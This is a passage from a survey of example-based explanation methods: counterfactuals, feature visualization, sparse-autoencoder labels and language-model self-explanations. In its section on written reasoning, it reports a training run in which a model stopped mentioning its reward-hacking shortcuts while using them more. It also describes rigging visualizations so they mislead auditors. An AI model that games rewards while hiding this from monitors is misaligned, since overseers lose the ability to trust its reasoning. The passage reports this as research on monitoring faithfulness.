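| Difference in video statistics (lower is better) | 0.53 | 275.44 |

The attack scored best on every measure, although its changes were meaningless to a person. It scored best even on the last two measures, which researchers often use to judge realism, because they compared the altered videos with the originals.

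*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It must be realistic, small changes to it must not reverse the new prediction, and the change from the query must point straight across the decision boundary. The last condition is too strict. For the refused loan applicant, only the point with an income of 32 and a debt of 6 lies straight across the boundary, so "An income of 40 would have been enough" would fail the condition even though it is exactly true of the bank's model.

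Because nobody can check these conditions directly for images, several papers use a second classifier trained on the same task. They count a counterfactual as non-adversarial if it changes both classifiers' predictions. Adversarial noise often exploits one network's particular parameters, so it is less likely to change another network's prediction. The test is useful, but it can reject an accurate explanation. If the first classifier has a quirk that the second doesn't share, a counterfactual that reveals it will look adversarial.

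The test can also favour a method that uses a classifier similar to the second one. Zeid and Bender guide their search with a smoothed copy of the classifier, which responds less abruptly to small changes. With this copy, 86.7% of successful counterfactuals on CelebA also changed the second classifier's prediction, up from 44.4%. But they trained the second classifier in much the same way as the smoothed copy, so part of the improvement may come from this similarity.

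### Classifiers with a planted shortcut

A better test would use a classifier whose decision rule researchers already know. SportBalls doesn't provide one. Researchers know which features a good soccer ball detector should use, but Vaeth and colleagues' classifier learned its rule from the data and may use different features.

Some researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, as Joshi and colleagues did with gender, to get a better idea of what the classifier relies on. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses two such datasets. In Square, the correct label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the brightness of the background matched the label in 98% of the training images. In the paper's version of CelebA, gender was a similar shortcut for blond hair. On test images without the planted correlation, the Square classifier was right only 51.1%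 of the time, about what it would achieve using the background alone, so it is known to rely mainly on the background.

Bender and Morik tested whether counterfactuals could help correct the classifiers. If a counterfactual changed the prediction without changing the feature that should matter, they added it to the training data with its original label and retrained the classifier. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that also changed a second classifier's prediction, and the percentage of the original classifier's errors that retraining removed.

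| Method | Square: changed both | Square: errors removed | CelebA: changed both | CelebA: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 | 8.8 | 12.0 | −5.6 |
| DiDAE | 17.5 | 82.6 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| SCE | 36.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 23.4 |

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCE, which uses a smoothed classifier for guidance and blocks the regions it has already changed, so that its next counterfactual has to show something else. Bender and Morik's DiDAE splits an image's internal representation into separate directions, changes one and turns the result back into an image. It makes about 64 Square images a second, while SCE makes one every 50 seconds.

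DiME and ACE did not help on Square, where the shortcut was a bright or dark background. This is probably because changing the background alters most of the pixels, which a method that rewards closeness to the original image penalizes. DiDAE had an advantage because Bender and Morik gave it directions that matched the four factors used to create the images. A version that found its own directions still removed 75.7% of the errors, but it used a representation trained on the same four factors.

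Zeid and Bender ran a similar test on images of lymph node tissue, with malignant samples from one hospital and benign ones from another. Their method removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, and the next best, SCE, removed 22.2%. On CelebA, DiME and SCE-LITE-HQ each removed about 22% of the errors. All of SCE-LITE-HQ's successful counterfactuals also changed the second classifier's prediction, but only 19% of DiME's did. Counterfactuals can therefore help to correct a classifier even if most of them fail this usual test for adversarial noise.

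Researchers who plant a shortcut know one feature that the classifier probably uses, but not all the features it uses. The CelebA classifier in Bender and Morik's experiment was right 74.3% of the time on balanced test images, so it must have used both gender and hair colour, or something related to hair colour. Researchers can therefore check whether the counterfactuals reveal the shortcut, but not whether any one counterfactual image fully explains the prediction.

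Generated counterfactuals have also revealed a possible shortcut that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues used BTTF to change videos until a classifier of human actions labelled them "kicking". The people in the new videos stepped backwards instead of kicking. Wang and colleagues then found that many of the kicking videos in the training data showed two people, one of whom moved back to avoid the kick. The classifier had plausibly confused the two actions. Running the classifier on real videos of people stepping backwards would test this without relying on the generator.

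## Images that show what a neuron or class responds to

A counterfactual explains one prediction, though it may hint at what a classifier associates with a whole class, such as "kicking". Other examples directly explain a class or a single part of the network. The smallest part that researchers usually study is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds the results, and typically replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is the neuron's activation. In image networks, researchers often study a channel, which repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture. The term "unit" can refer to either a neuron or a channel.

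An analyst can search a dataset for the real images that activate a unit most, or use an algorithm to construct an image that strongly activates it.

### Constructing an image from noise

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, keeps the network fixed and changes the image:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient of the unit's activation for every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation: new image = image + step size × gradient.
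4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

The search may stop at a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

Suppose that a neuron looks at a row of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is

a = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄.

The noise (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) gives an activation of −0.2 before the neuron replaces negative values with zero. A step of size 0.1 changes the row to (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and raises the activation to 0.2. After six steps the row is (1, 1, 0, 0), with an activation of 2. The picture is now a sharp edge between white and black, which is what this neuron detects.

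To visualize a class, the algorithm maximizes the class's score in the last layer. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends using the raw score instead of the probability, because the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

In a real network, the basic method mostly produces noise and fine repetitive patterns like those in adversarial examples. Researchers therefore add a regularizer to steer the search towards more natural images. Some regularizers penalize differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.

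A regularizer also affects what the picture shows. If the four-pixel search subtracts twice the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, the best row becomes (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0). This row is a blurred edge with an activation of 1.5, although the neuron responds more strongly to a sharp edge.

The strongest regularizers are learned priors, models of what real images look like. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched only among images that a generator network could produce. The results look far more natural but, as with generated counterfactuals, it may be unclear which features come from the prior rather than from the network being explained.

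### Searching for real images

Real images need no regularizer. The analyst runs the network on a large dataset, ranks the images by how strongly they activate the unit, and shows perhaps the top nine. The analyst can also look further down the ranking to see what activates the unit moderately.

Olah and colleagues argue for constructing images mainly because real images mix the causes of a neuron's response with things that merely accompany them. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces too, so they can't reveal which of the two a neuron detects. But constructed images can also mislead. The image constructed for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The real images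 that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

Some units have no common element. Another one responded to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations in an experiment. It used GoogLeNet, an image classifier already several years old. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

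Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real images, 82% after seeing constructed ones, and close to 50% with no images. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. In a second experiment with 23 people, they were right 91% of the time with real images and 72% with constructed ones. Experts did no better than laypeople.

The test photographs were real, which might seem to give real images an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want to know how networks handle real images. A more serious limitation is that they chose test photographs from the two extremes of activation to make the task as easy as possible.

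Constructed images could still be better at showing what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs that strongly activated a unit. The researchers made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a plain square. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. The participants, 323 online workers and two of the researchers, had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

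The online workers were right about 67% of the time with constructed images, 66% to 67% with real images or alternatives, and 60% with no images. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. The images helped a little, but the constructed ones were not clearly better than the others. The squares were all the same size, so the experiment couldn't test finer distinctions, such as whether a unit detects an eye or its pupil.

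*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first kind of test to 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Larger networks and larger training sets made no practical difference to people's scores, even though the largest network had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. People scored about 80% with real images, and constructed images were less helpful for every network.

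For two of the networks, they also tested people on photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply with real images and almost to chance with constructed ones. People had apparently learned to recognize a unit's most extreme inputs, but not how it responds to others.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program. It compares each test photograph with the two sets of examples, using a measure of visual similarity trained on human judgments. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. They applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

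Constructed images have improved since these experiments. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those caused by real images of the class, or by real patches that activate the unit. It does this instead of maximizing the activation. When a separate model, CLIP, identified the classes in images made from one network, it was right for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of those from MACO, a leading earlier method, and 69% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a human study also described VITAL's images more accurately. But VITAL needs real examples to start from, and recognizing a class in a picture is easier than predicting how a unit will respond to new pictures.

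### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. In one example, they replaced a unit F, which detects feathers, with a unit A whose visualization shows a doughnut. Their circuit also uses a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a constructed image. It works like this:

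A = max(0, D − k × E) + max(0, F − k × (1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a constructed image, E is 0 and A equals D. The search starts from noise, which E recognizes as artificial, so it follows the doughnut unit all the way.

When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the visualizations of every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. An auditor therefore can't rely on visualizations of a network whose owner has something to hide. Real examples aren't a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate those too.

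Visualizations of ordinary networks can also be unrepresentative. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by a constructed image of a class, such as "cat", with those caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, activations for the constructed cat differed from those for real cats about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated things did. They became more similar only in the last third, so the network largely uses different processing to classify the constructed image as a cat than it uses for real cat photographs.

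They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal little about the rest of it. The bank's loan formula illustrates this. Suppose that income can range from 0 to 100 and debt from 0 to 50, in thousands of pounds, and compare these two formulas:

s = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

s = 0.15 × income − 0.1 × debt − 7

Both models give their highest score, 8, to an applicant with an income of 100 and no debt, and their lowest, −12, to one with no income and a debt of 50. A perfect visualization of the extremes would be the same for both. But an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 1 on the first model and −0.5 on the second, so only the first approves the loan.

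Geirhos and colleagues show that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extremes of a unit's activation can guarantee a better prediction for a new input than always guessing the midpoint. Nor can any method guarantee to identify whether the new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and Borowski's participants did learn something from constructed images of ordinary units. But the result does show that a better regularizer can't make activation maximization a reliable description of an unknown network.

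### From neurons to features

Because many neurons are polysemantic, researchers now often study features instead. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the latent space, which usually involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h. Training minimizes

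squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the entries of h,

where the second term keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of h measures how active one feature is.

An SAE can have thousands of features, and nobody knows in advance what any of them means. The usual solution is to collect each feature's strongest examples and have a language model describe what they have in common. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a typical early procedure for features of a language model:

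1. Measure the feature's activation on every token in 50,000 fragments of text.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, with the activations marked on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Ask GPT-4 what makes the feature active. The answer becomes the label.
4. Give the label to a second model, which predicts the activations for five other strong fragments and five random ones.
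5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score.

### How researchers score the labels

Many later tests check only whether the feature is active at all. In SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, a language model writes the label and then predicts which new texts will activate the feature. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the score is the share of correct predictions.

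This share can flatter a label that is too broad. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) therefore uses four texts that activate the feature and four that don't, and combines the two success rates:

score = 2 × (share of active texts matched) × (share of inactive texts rejected) ÷ (sum of the two shares).

Suppose a feature detects capital cities and its label is "places". The label matches all four active texts but also three of the four inactive ones, which mention villages and rivers. It is right in five of eight cases (62.5%), but its score is only 2 × 1 × 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4, and a label that matches every text scores 0.

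Random inactive texts would rarely mention villages and rivers, so they make a weak test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also uses two language models, each testing the labels the other wrote.

A high score may still have little to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a common test in which a language model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In one stored test, all 20 active excerpts were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token, while the five inactive excerpts had marks at random positions. A model could tell the two groups apart by where the marks were. The paper also cites two studies in which SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones when the language model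 had random parameters or the features were random directions. Good labels are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

### What the strongest examples leave out

The strongest examples are a poor guide to moderate activations, as the 2023 experiment showed with its harder test photographs. SAE features have the same problem. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests features without labels and finds that accuracy often drops sharply between the strongest and weakest activating examples. To address this, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range.

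The examples also don't show which inputs fit the label but fail to activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for such inputs by generating new texts that resemble a feature's examples. Eight features scored over 0.9 on the usual test but responded to none of the new texts. Three of them may have failed because the new texts began immediately with the relevant words. The other five had convincing labels that described only part of what was needed to activate them.

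An input that activates a feature doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests this effect by giving a blank white image to a model that can describe pictures, artificially switching on one feature, and asking the model what it sees. If the model answers "stripes", the feature can make it report stripes. This is causal evidence, but a blank image with one feature forced on is an unusual input, so the model may behave differently with photographs.

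### Examples from diffusion models

Diffusion models offer a stronger prior than the generators of 2016. One approach is to search for a text prompt whose images activate the unit. DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt as a list of numbers, which people can't read. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search to real words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the result, and the classifier's response guides the next choice of words. Another model then writes a report on the images. The method doesn't need the classifier's training data, which helps if the data are private.

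In one study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps of what the classifier attended to. They more often chose DEXTER's images for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for similarity in shape, texture and colour. Words probably capture meaning and context better than they capture these visual details.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid prompts for this reason. Their method, EnergyDPS, uses the feature's activation to guide the diffusion model directly. It aims to draw images with probability proportional to

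p(x) × exp(β × activation),

where p(x) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose that a feature's activation is 0 for 90% of images, 1 for 9% and 2 for 1%, and that β makes each extra unit of activation count ten times as much. The weights are then 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so about a third of the generated images come from each group. A search for the strongest examples would show only the last group.

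Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features of DINOv3, a vision network. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Images generated by EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, compared with 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. The study didn't include real images, so it can't show whether generated images now show concepts more clearly than real ones.

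In another experiment, they added a second goal, matching a fixed text, and gradually increased its influence. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content of the images changed considerably. Very different images can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the prior helps determine which of them people see. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that the network also responds to.

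## Explanations written by language models

When a language model labels the features of a sparse autoencoder, it describes examples that a program has selected. Language models can also write explanations of individual predictions, in three roles:

- rewording the results of another explanation method
- writing altered texts that researchers use to test a different model
- explaining the language model's own answer

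The results can look alike on the page, but different evidence supports them.

### Rewording another method's results

The refused loan applicant's SHAP scores were −0.5 for income and −1 for debt. A language model could reword them as "Your debt is above average, which lowered your score twice as much as your below-average income did." The evidence for this sentence is the SHAP calculation, because the language model doesn't analyze the bank's model. The sentence therefore can't describe the bank's model more faithfully than the scores do.

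*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a method such as SHAP produces an explanation meant to match the model, and experts help to refine it. A language model then rewrites the result in everyday language for people such as patients and bank customers.

The rewording can introduce new errors. For example, the language model might add that people with large debts often fail to repay. This may be true, but it isn't in the SHAP scores or the bank's formula. Zhong's rule that the final stage of an explanation may not add new claims would exclude this statement. A developer can enforce the rule by comparing each claim with the scores, which is easy for two features but laborious for a long report.

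### Editing text to test a classifier

A text can express a concept such as poor service in many words spread over several sentences, so scores for single words may not show how much the concept matters. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, estimate its effect by editing the text:

1. Choose a concept and a new value for it, such as changing the ambiance in a restaurant review from bad to good.
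2. Draw a diagram of which concepts influence which others.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite the review with the new value, keeping certain other concepts fixed.
4. Run the classifier on both versions and calculate

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text).

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.55 probability of being positive, and gives a rewrite that changes the ambiance a probability of 0.85. The estimated effect of the ambiance is the difference, 0.30. If a second rewrite gets 0.79, its estimate is 0.24, and the average of the two estimates is 0.27. Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several rewrites improved the estimates.

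The causal diagram determines what the rewrite may change. Suppose an analyst wants to test how education affects a classifier of job applications. If age influences both education and work experience, it is a confounder, and the analyst has to keep it fixed. If education influences work experience, then experience is a mediator and may change along with education, unless the analyst wants only the direct effect of education, in which case experience stays fixed too.

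The evidence is the difference between the classifier's two outputs, and the language model only supplies the test case. *LLMs as Counterfactual Explanation Modules* (2023) similarly has ChatGPT write counterfactuals for a separate text classifier, then runs the classifier on them to check that they change its prediction. If a rewrite meant to change the ambiance also makes the food sound better, the measured effect of ambiance includes some of the effect of food. This is a real risk, since *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that language models write fluent counterfactuals but struggle to keep the changes small.

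Gat and colleagues tested their method on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time. They estimated the effects of 24 such changes on five models, and the language model's edits gave very good results. They also tried matching, which finds an existing review that has the concept's new value but otherwise resembles the original. Matching was less accurate but up to 1,000 times faster.

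### A benchmark with known effects

People wrote CEBaB's reference texts, so edits score better on the benchmark when they resemble a person's. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead built a benchmark from artificial texts whose causes they control. To create a job application, they use equations to set the values of concepts such as gender, education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, an invented persona and a template based on real statements.

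Each counterfactual changes one concept and keeps the persona, the template and all random numbers the same. If gender influences education in the equations, changing gender may also change education. GPT-4o then writes the statement again from the updated values, with its own randomness switched off. The benchmark contains about 3,200 text pairs, including interviews with nurses about workplace violence and medical forum posts about symptoms.

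Toker and colleagues used five models to compare several ways of estimating the effects. The table gives averages for individual texts. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect on an output.

| Source of the comparison text | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
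| Matched by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matched by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matched by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The language model's edits ranked the effects correctly about as often as guessing would, which reverses the result on CEBaB. Gat and colleagues had proved that counterfactual methods always rank average effects correctly. But their proof assumes that the edited texts get the same average predictions as texts from a real intervention, and actual edits may not meet that condition.

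Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a short review, but such an edit may not follow the causes behind a text. Their benchmark probably also favours matching, because the texts available for matching come from the same artificial process as the correct answers. With real job applications, the two may not share a source. The best matching method did much better on one of the trained networks, DeBERTa (an error of 0.16), than on GPT-4o (0.48).

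The same pairs of texts show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. GPT-4o reacted less than the trained models to gender and age in the job applications, which Toker and colleagues attribute to deliberate choices in its later training. But it reacted more strongly to race than any other model in the interviews about workplace violence.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

A language model can also write a counterfactual for its own prediction. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Each model answered a question, then revised the question so that its answer would change to a given target. It then answered the revised question in a new conversation.

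The table shows how often the new answer was the target, and how much of the text the successful revisions changed.

| Task | Target reached: median of the models (range) | Text changed (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% (42–99%) | 42–80% |
| Hypothetical decisions about people | 84% (33–90%) | 14–61% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 82% (65–88%) | 34–57% |
| Relation between two sentences | 72% (23–91%) | 29–45% |
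| Income from a description of a person | 53% (0–100%) | 5–69% |
| School mathematics problems | 4% (0–13%) | 5–79% |

One mathematics problem asked for the weight of a box of sweets, and Llama correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, Llama increased the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but Llama answered 26.

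Results could change greatly if the earlier conversation stayed in the model's context. In mathematics, the larger Gemma model's success rate rose from 6% to 85%, presumably because it could copy the target from that conversation. A fair test therefore needs a new conversation. The larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six tasks, but the same comparison gave mixed results for Mistral and Gemma.

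These tests can't show whether a smaller revision would have worked. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses three tasks simple enough that the smallest successful revision can be found. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features, and each model made a prediction for every combination of values (1,600 to 1,936 per task), which revealed its complete decision boundary.

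Mayne and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range, then averaging the results. Suppose a language model decided loans by the bank's formula, for incomes up to 100 and debts up to 50. The nearest approvals, such as an income of 40 with the same debt, are 0.05 away from the refused applicant. An income of 100 with no debt would also get the loan, but it is 0.45 away, so its excess distance is 0.40. An income of 33 is very close, but the applicant would still be refused.

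The models made both kinds of mistake. When they only had to change the prediction, they usually succeeded, but with much larger changes than necessary. o3 succeeded every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When the target was a house worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the smallest possible change.

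When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction, the models usually proposed changes that were too small to alter it. The average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. o3 succeeded about 40% of the time, although its successful answers had an excess distance of only 0.01 to 0.02. The share of answers that gave exactly the smallest change rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

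Mayne and colleagues checked possible causes of these failures. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain o3's failures either, since o3 always identified the closest of four points. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer. Instructing it to make such predictions raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They point out that standard training doesn't reward models for predicting their own behaviour.

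Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a clearer benefit from size. Across ten Llama and Qwen models tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Their measure of closeness compares the revision with the original text, not with the smallest change that would work, so the result doesn't contradict the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues observed.

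When asked to identify the reasons for their answer before revising the text, the models made smaller revisions. These were more plausible as explanations, because they more often changed words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often.

Until someone runs the model on it, a self-generated counterfactual is only a prediction, and these experiments show that it may well be wrong.

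### Testing written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Models can also write a justification afterwards. Either text may sound convincing without mentioning what caused the answer, and researchers have several ways to check:

- Add a reason. *Faithfulness Tests For Natural Language Explanations* describes a program that inserts words into the input until the prediction changes. If the new explanation doesn't mention them, it has left out something that mattered.
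- Keep only the stated reasons. The same paper builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model makes the same prediction.
- Alter the reasoning. A researcher cuts a chain of thought short or inserts a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the text.

Checking only whether the prediction changes can be misleading. Suppose one inserted word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.55 to 0.45, and another lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60. Only the first changes the prediction, but the second has a much larger effect. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore measures whether explanations mention words with large effects more often than words with small ones. An explanation that repeats the whole input would pass the test of adding a reason, but it gets no credit on this measure because it mentions every word regardless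 of effect.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Models sometimes learn shortcuts to a high score, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

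*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring only the wording would have seen a large improvement while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased.

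The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. About one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even before the penalty had any effect.

### Intrinsic or post-hoc?

An explanation that a model writes after its answer is post-hoc, because it can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is harder to classify. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning is part of the process that leads to the answer. A model may need it, for instance, to keep track of the steps in a long multiplication.

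Even if a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the reasoning may not state the real cause. Suppose a model reads a loan application and the applicant's name influences its output. It writes "The debt is too high" and then "refuse". Deleting the sentence about debt might change the answer, because "refuse" is a likely continuation of it. But the name led the model to write that sentence. A researcher would have to change the name as well as the reasoning to detect the name's influence.

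*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models, groups explanation methods mainly by the architecture of the model they explain, but also records the stage at which the explanation is produced. It labels 20 of the 24 methods in its overview "post-hoc" and the other four, which use chains of thought or self-explanation, "prompt-time".

Mumuni and Mumuni's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* separates methods that explain language models from those that use language models to explain other models. This distinguishes self-explanation from the other two roles. However, their division into ante-hoc and post-hoc stages doesn't suit a chain of thought. Asking a trained model to reason before it answers isn't ante-hoc, because it requires no new design, and it is hardly the unobtrusive analysis they call post-hoc, because it can change the answer.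 Zhong lists language-model explanations among intrinsically interpretable techniques, which is too generous unless tests show that the text reflects the cause of the answer.

"Prompt-time" avoids this mistake because it refers only to when the text appears. But it covers methods that work in opposite orders. Of the four, least-to-most prompting has a model solve a series of simpler questions before giving the final answer. WT5 gives its prediction before its explanation, so the explanation is post-hoc in the ordinary sense.

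## How well examples help people

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so they can't show whether the explanation helps anyone. The argument that examples help people is mostly psychological. People learn from past cases and often wonder what might have happened instead, so example-based and counterfactual explanations should be easy to use. Researchers have seldom checked this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any test with users.

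### What researchers measure

Studies of explanations with human participants measure four main things:

- Preference: which explanations people like, trust or say they understand.
- Predicting the model: whether people can tell what the model will output for a new case.
- Error detection: whether people notice when the model is wrong.
- Joint decisions: how well a person decides with the model's help, compared with the person alone and the model alone.

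An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a loan officer who learns that the bank's model counts debt double can predict its decisions, but can't spot its mistakes without knowing which borrowers repay.

Better joint decisions don't prove that people understand the model either. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. The officer alone is right about 70, including 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. An explanation that persuades the officer to follow the model every time raises their score from 70 to 80, but they now make 10 mistakes they would have avoided alone. Following a wrong prediction is called over-reliance. If the officer followed the model only when it was right and otherwise used their own judgment, the score would be 90.

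### Preference

People generally like examples. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues had online workers compare explanation methods for images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples for everything except text sentiment, where they preferred LIME's highlighted words.

People can like an explanation without learning more from it. In *LEAFAGE* (2018), people who saw similar houses rated explanations of a house's predicted value more highly than people who saw feature scores or no explanation. They also had the highest average score on an objective test of understanding, but did not score significantly higher than people who saw no explanation.

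An informative explanation can make people think less of a system. Jin and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues with 1,150 users of an online drawing game. Users who saw similar drawings felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Counterfactual examples did not always improve users' opinions of the AI, partly because they exposed its limitations.

Whether people prefer rules or examples also depends on the task. In one user study covered by the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), people trusted rules more when making decisions, but trusted examples more in a simpler substitute task.

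### Predicting the model

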